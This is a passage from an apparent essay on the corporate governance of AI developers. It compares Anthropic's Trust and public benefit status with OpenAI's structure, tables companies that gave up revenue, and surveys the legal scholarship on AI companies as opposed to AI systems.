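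Comparing three companies cannot settle how much structure matters, though. They compete for the same customers, chips and researchers, so they would tend to grow more alike even if structure had some effect. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without its Trust. Decisions that went against financial interest are also difficult to recognise, because a company can nearly always give a commercial reason for being careful. Still, Lévesque's claim that financial interest prevails in every conflict is so broad that one clear exception would disprove it.

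### When companies have given up money

| Decision | Structure at the time | What the company gave up | Possible commercial motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google stops censoring its Chinese search engine, 2010 | Ordinary corporation under its founders | Most of its search business in China | Hackers in China had attacked it |
| The pharmacy chain CVS stops selling tobacco, 2014 | Ordinary corporation | About $2 billion of sales a year | It wanted to grow in health care |
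| Anthropic holds back its first Claude model, 2022 | PBC, before the Trust | The chance to launch before ChatGPT | It was young and had few staff |
| Anthropic stops serving Chinese-controlled companies, 2025 | PBC with the Trust | Several hundred million dollars of revenue, by its own account | The ban could slow Chinese competitors |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | PBC with the Trust | A contract worth up to $200 million | The refusal could attract customers and staff |

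Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022 was probably the most expensive of its three decisions. It had trained a version by that summer, months before ChatGPT came out, but held it back partly because it feared starting a race. ChatGPT then became the best-known AI product in the world. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, but the Trust did not exist until the following year, so it cannot be the reason for the decision.

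The dispute with the Pentagon allows a closer comparison, because several AI companies faced similar demands from the same customer. In February 2026 the Pentagon insisted on using Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the defence secretary declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, which also threatened its business with defence contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

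Anthropic took a serious risk, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies always put money first. The contract itself was worth less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but nobody knew in February how much other business the company would lose because of the label.

Corporate structure does not explain the different answers very well. OpenAI has the stricter rule on paper, since its directors must ignore profit on safety and security, yet it signed. There is no public sign that Anthropic's Trust asked for the refusal. Amodei announced it himself, and it matched views he had held for years. The Trust and PBC status may have made refusing easier by protecting him from investors who disagreed, but a founder with enough votes at an ordinary corporation could also have refused.

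Google and CVS had no special structure. Google's founders controlled its shareholder votes when it gave up its Chinese search engine, while CVS's directors had to justify the lost sales to ordinary shareholders. In 2018 Google also let its Pentagon contract lapse because its employees objected. In all these cases, the beliefs of leaders and staff seem to have mattered more than the company's legal form.

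The delays that OpenAI's safety committee asked for are less dramatic but better evidence that structure changes what companies do. The committee has the power to ask for delays because the charity kept control of the company, though Altman might have agreed to them anyway.

### Do rivals simply take the business?

Even a company that accepts a loss may not make the world safer. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at only one or two companies will achieve little, because companies without guardians will "rush to seize" whatever business the cautious ones give up. Anthropic used a similar argument in February 2026 when it weakened its promise to pause development.

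How much caution achieves depends on how much of the business rivals take and how carefully they handle it. Suppose that a product would cause harm *H*. If the company refuses to sell it, rivals pick up a fraction *r* of the business and do *k* times as much harm with each sale. The refusal then prevents

*H* × (1 − *rk*)

If a company refuses business and equally careful rivals take 90% of it, the refusal prevents 10% of the harm. If those rivals cause 20% more harm for the same amount of business, the refusal increases the harm by 8%. A cautious company should therefore worry about who will replace it, especially when its competitors are less careful.

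But rivals do not always pick up all the sales a company gives up. When CVS stopped selling cigarettes, its customers could often buy them on the same street. Researchers at the company still estimated that total cigarette sales fell by about 1% in states where CVS had a large share of the pharmacy market. In a later study, they found that households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38% more likely than others to stop buying cigarettes. CVS had an interest in these results, but they suggest that a little inconvenience can matter even when the same product is sold nearby.

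Substitutes for the most advanced AI models are less perfect, at least for a while. If a laboratory is four months ahead and holds back a model that is good at breaking into computers, software companies have up to four months to repair their systems. The delay is useful even if a rival later releases something just as powerful, but much less so if the rival is only two weeks behind.

Some dangers also come from a company's own conduct and do not shift to a competitor when the company prevents them. If OpenAI stops its test agents from breaking into other companies' systems, its rivals will not start doing so as a result. The same applies when a company protects its model from theft. Guardians who insist on better security can therefore reduce the total danger even if every other company ignores them.

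The argument about rivals is also convenient for the laboratories. Each can say that slowing down is pointless because the others would carry on, and each may be right about the others. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians would need to be widespread to bring much public benefit. They do not expect companies to adopt guardians voluntarily without a kill switch, and a kill switch would weaken the guardians' ability to protect the public.

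## Why have legal scholars written less about AI companies than about AI systems?

Legal scholars have written about AI systems for decades. They began to study the structure of AI companies in earnest only at the end of 2023, and they have concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic. This is partly because very few AI companies had an unusual structure to write about.

### Systems, boardrooms and companies

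Most legal scholarship on AI concerns what AI systems do and who should pay for the harm they cause. Mihailis Diamantis's *Reasonable AI* (2025), for instance, proposes a negligence standard. Other scholars want AI systems to obey the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes a proposal to make AI systems follow a duty of loyalty to their users, an idea taken from fiduciary law. The duty would work the same way whoever controlled the company that made the system.

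Other scholars write about boards and managers that use AI. In their ECGI essay *Self-Driving Corporations?*, John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller expect machines to replace human directors first in subsidiaries with very limited tasks. If algorithms ever run companies entirely, they suggest strict liability for the algorithms' unlawful acts, with compulsory insurance. The companies in this research could be banks or shipping lines that have never trained a model.

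Scholars who study the companies that build AI, such as Weiss and Fried and Reiter, ask who controls those companies and for whose benefit. Some work falls between scholarship on companies and scholarship on systems. For example, Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, examines rules that a company wrote for its own system: the 79-page "constitution" in which Anthropic set out the values and behaviour it wants from Claude.

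### How large is the gap?

Nobody seems to have published a count of legal articles about AI companies. *Return of the AI* (Rosca, Covrig and colleagues, 2020) comes closest. It found 3,931 law journal articles from 1960 to 2018 that mention artificial intelligence, and used software to sort them by vocabulary into 35 topics. Patents, military technology and self-driving vehicles each have a topic, but the companies that build AI do not. The nearest topic is "labour/corporate", whose typical words include "employee" and "worker".

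This is weak evidence about the present because the count stops before OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, and a handful of articles would have been too few to form a topic anyway.

Scholars' own descriptions are better evidence that this literature is small. In 2026 Weiss still called the work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures a "developing body of literature". He cites seven examples in two footnotes, the oldest from late November 2023. Even if he left out nine works for each one he listed, there would be only about 70. By comparison, more than 2,500 legal publications had referred to AI by 2015, although many mention it only in passing.

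Fried and Reiter also use the word "underexplored", but only about the danger that mission guardians will do too much, not about AI companies in general.

### Testing the explanations

Secrecy limited what legal scholars could find out about AI companies, but it does not explain why so few tried. Fried and Reiter had to analyse Anthropic's kill switch without its full terms, which were not public. But companies also keep their most advanced models secret, as Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, and scholars have still written about AI systems. Some company documents were also available to anyone who asked. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on an internet forum, is based on the certificate and its earlier versions, obtained from the State of Delaware.

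Slow publishing is a more convincing reason. Weiss presented his paper at conferences in 2024, but by the time it was published in 2026, OpenAI had replaced the structure the paper was mainly about. Fan and Nguyen's article, published in spring 2025, included xAI among the companies that had written a public aim into their governance, but xAI had quietly given up its benefit status about a year earlier. Fried and Reiter's paper is from May 2026, and only six months later Anthropic's listing changed who could use the kill switch.

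Although AI systems change even faster than the companies that make them, an article about liability for chatbots stays useful when a company replaces its chatbot. An article about OpenAI's profit caps has been mainly of historical interest since the caps ended in October 2025.

Another explanation is that corporate lawyers have traditionally studied relations between managers and investors, and left harm to outsiders to regulators. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, calls one theory that supports this habit nonsense. The theory is that stockholders profit only after a company has satisfied everyone else with a legitimate claim on it. Strine objects that companies pay out profits all the time and never fully compensate society for the damage their products cause.

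The timing of corporate scholars' interest in OpenAI fits well with the explanation that they keep to their field's traditional subjects. OpenAI adopted its capped-profit structure in 2019, and few of them took much notice until its board dismissed the chief executive, the kind of event they are used to studying. But many had already spent years debating whether companies should serve society, so tradition cannot be the whole reason.

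A less convincing explanation is that technology lawyers and corporate lawyers both neglected the subject because they read different journals. Fan and Nguyen teach business law and published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. The *Arizona State Law Journal* published a major article on regulating AI systems in 2024 and Weiss's article in 2026. Scholastica, which handles submissions to law reviews, reported that "artificial intelligence" was the tenth most common keyword and "corporate law" the twelfth among articles accepted through it in 2025, so editors clearly wanted both subjects.

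Finally, legislators have mostly written rules about AI systems. The European Union's 2021 proposal sorted AI by its uses, and after ChatGPT the EU added duties for general-purpose models. These duties fall on companies, but they are the same whether a charity or a founder controls the company, so a scholar can analyse them without asking who elects the board. This must have drawn some scholars towards studying systems. But Rosca and colleagues found that legal research on AI had been growing sharply since 2016, five years before the EU's proposal, so the statutes strengthened an interest that scholars already had.

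Legal scholars have written less about AI companies than about AI systems probably mostly because there are few such companies and the first crisis was recent. The literature is not small for the number of companies involved, since few private companies of any kind have had as many articles written about their boards as OpenAI.

### How the questions changed after 2023

In October 2023 Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who designed Anthropic's Trust, described how it was supposed to work. Twenty days later OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and other scholars began writing about what had failed. Paul Oudin and Teodora Groza's *The Governance of AI Companies* is dated 24 November, two days after Altman's return. Tallarita's article on the profit motive followed in early December. In January 2024 Michael Peregrine, Robert Louthian and Charles Elson wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog about the lessons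 of OpenAI for boards in every industry.

By October 2024 scholars were asking which legal form suited an AI company. Brett McDonnell and Alan Rozenshtein wrote in Lawfare that a pure nonprofit would struggle to raise capital and might be too cautious, which would delay the benefits of AI. They also worried that its directors would be hard to hold to account.

Proposals and broader theories followed in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence*, the *Harvard Law Review*'s survey of legal developments, included the chapter on amoral drift, and Fan and Nguyen proposed their compulsory safety committee. Levine-Schnur and Ofir announced their article on hybrid companies on 29 October, the day after OpenAI completed its restructuring.

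In 2026 scholars turned to the new structures and how they had performed. In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, whose abstract LexBlog published, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that OpenAI uses the PBC form backwards. Delaware designed the form for businesses that add a public purpose, so the law protects directors who give up some profit for that purpose. Because OpenAI started with the purpose and added profit, the same law protects its directors when they give up some of the purpose for profit.

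This is a good criticism of OpenAI's ordinary commercial decisions, but it is weaker for decisions about safety and security, where the company's certificate requires directors to consider only the mission.

The subject now appears in teaching materials too. In Open Casebook's *Corporate Governance*, a chapter in a casebook on AI law, students consider how hybrid structures like OpenAI's deal with the challenges of developing AI. The readings, which the editors last checked in January 2025, include McDonnell and Rozenshtein's article. They also include an introductory text on corporations and shareholders' rights, presumably because students taking AI law may not have studied company law.

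### What scholars can study now

In early October 2026, loops still had to infer part of Anthropic's structure. Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October, and Mowshowitz published a close reading within two days. Two weeks after the filing, Tallarita discussed it in the podcast episode *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10* (Frazier, 2026).

Scholars can now compare Anthropic's terms with those of SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet, and check what the company tells investors against what it tells the public. Mowshowitz noticed, for example, that in the filing Anthropic mentions the danger of human extinction only briefly and plays down its willingness to pay for safety.

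Votes will also become visible, because listed companies must report the results of shareholder meetings. The founders' company can carry any candidate with its 50.1%, but the total will show what the other voters think. If a candidate receives a fraction *t* of the general vote, and everyone votes, the support among Class A shares is

(*t* − 0.501) / 0.499

A candidate who wins 70% of the general vote would win only about 40% of the Class A votes. The founders hold some of those votes, so support among outside investors would be even lower.

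Scholars may learn less from share prices. If Anthropic's shares fell 4% on the day the Trust replaced a director, and similar shares fell 1%, investors might have thought the change made the company worth about 3% less. But a single fall could easily be a coincidence, and the Trust will not replace directors often enough to give scholars many more cases. OpenAI is also harder to study than Anthropic because it is still private.

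### Is corporate law already AI law?

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* that corporate law already is AI law, "not by design, but by structural necessity", because companies make the most important decisions about training, testing and release internally. He thinks people who look for AI law in statutes such as the EU's AI Act are looking in the wrong place.

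Corporate form decides who has authority over safety. It does not tell them how to use that authority.

The duty of oversight requires directors to pay attention to the company's central risks, and Gadinis thinks product liability cases will expand the list of those risks. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta to pay $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million over addictive designs that harmed a teenage user. After such a verdict, a board can no longer treat such designs as an ordinary business risk.

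Disclosure law requires companies to be truthful about AI but lets them say very little. Gadinis points out that Meta's entire warning to investors about AI risk in 2025 was one sentence. Courts mostly punish statements that someone can test. When investors sued over General Motors' robotaxi business, Cruise, a judge let them proceed over the statement about having the "human out of the loop", because remote operators had stepped in every four or five miles. She dismissed their claims over the statements about "fully autonomous" cars.

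These three bodies of law set limits, but Gadinis says companies write the actual rules for AI themselves, a process he calls "corporate ordering". At Microsoft, a committee of about 40 senior researchers and engineers develops the company's AI principles, and a binding internal standard puts them into practice. Staff sent more than 900 sensitive projects for special review, and the hardest cases could reach the chief executive.

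Such private rules can have serious consequences. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a user who was planning gun violence. According to Gadinis, a safety team wanted to tell the authorities, but OpenAI's leaders just closed the user's account, because the threat did not meet the company's threshold of "credible and imminent". In February 2026 the user carried out the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The Canadian government has since introduced a bill on online harms and is considering whether to require companies to report threats.

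Gadinis is right that these decisions happen inside companies and that corporate law determines who makes them. But his evidence doesn't justify calling the result "AI law", because outsiders can rarely enforce a company's internal rules, and the company can usually change them at will. He also claims that the EU's AI Act largely reproduces Microsoft's arrangements, but Hadfield writes that the EU modelled its original proposal on product safety regulation. Governments have influenced Microsoft too, since its framework for the most capable models comes from commitments it made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

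Gadinis does not think structure is enough. In *Berkeley Law professor* (Gadinis, 2026), an article on Anthropic's listing, he argues that the company's mission "needs machinery".

### Does structure distract from regulation?

Strine would start with regulation. He warns against trusting the developers of a new technology to behave well, and cites tobacco, asbestos and opioids as examples of what happens when society does not constrain companies. He thinks a company whose AI harms someone should at first be strictly liable, without the victim having to prove carelessness. If a subsidiary cannot pay, he thinks liability should pass up the chain of ownership until it reaches an owner who can. These proposals do not depend on whether the company has a trust or a public purpose.

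Levine-Schnur and Ofir fear that unusual structures can make companies look more accountable than they are. In *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026), they argue that OpenAI has neither the community-based board of a traditional charity nor the threat of takeover that disciplines an ordinary company. They want lawmakers either to make nonprofit control truly binding or to accept that these companies are profit-seeking businesses and regulate them accordingly.

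There is little sign that research on company structure has distracted legislators from regulation. By mid-2025, US state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 bills on AI, according to Hadfield. The concern is more convincing when a company cites its structure as a reason for the public to trust it, but careful study of the structure is also the best way to test that claim. Goldblatt thinks structure can even help regulators by making failures visible, which gives Congress a basis for new rules. Strine himself spends part of his article on how boards should govern AI.

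### Companies that scholars have hardly studied

The English-language research is overwhelmingly about American companies. Gadinis compares six companies and Fan and Nguyen compare three, all of them American. Weiss and Fried and Reiter concentrate on OpenAI and Anthropic. Scholars in Europe have also written mostly about OpenAI. Levine-Schnur and Ofir are a rare exception in recommending Apertus, an open model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre built as public infrastructure.

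DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France have received far less attention, at least in English, although local company law could lead to different conclusions about them. Chinese law requires companies to accommodate Communist Party organisations, so a study of who controls DeepSeek would have to cover more than its shareholders and directors. In Germany, employees elect up to half of a large company's supervisory board, so a large AI company there would have to give its staff a formal say over its managers.
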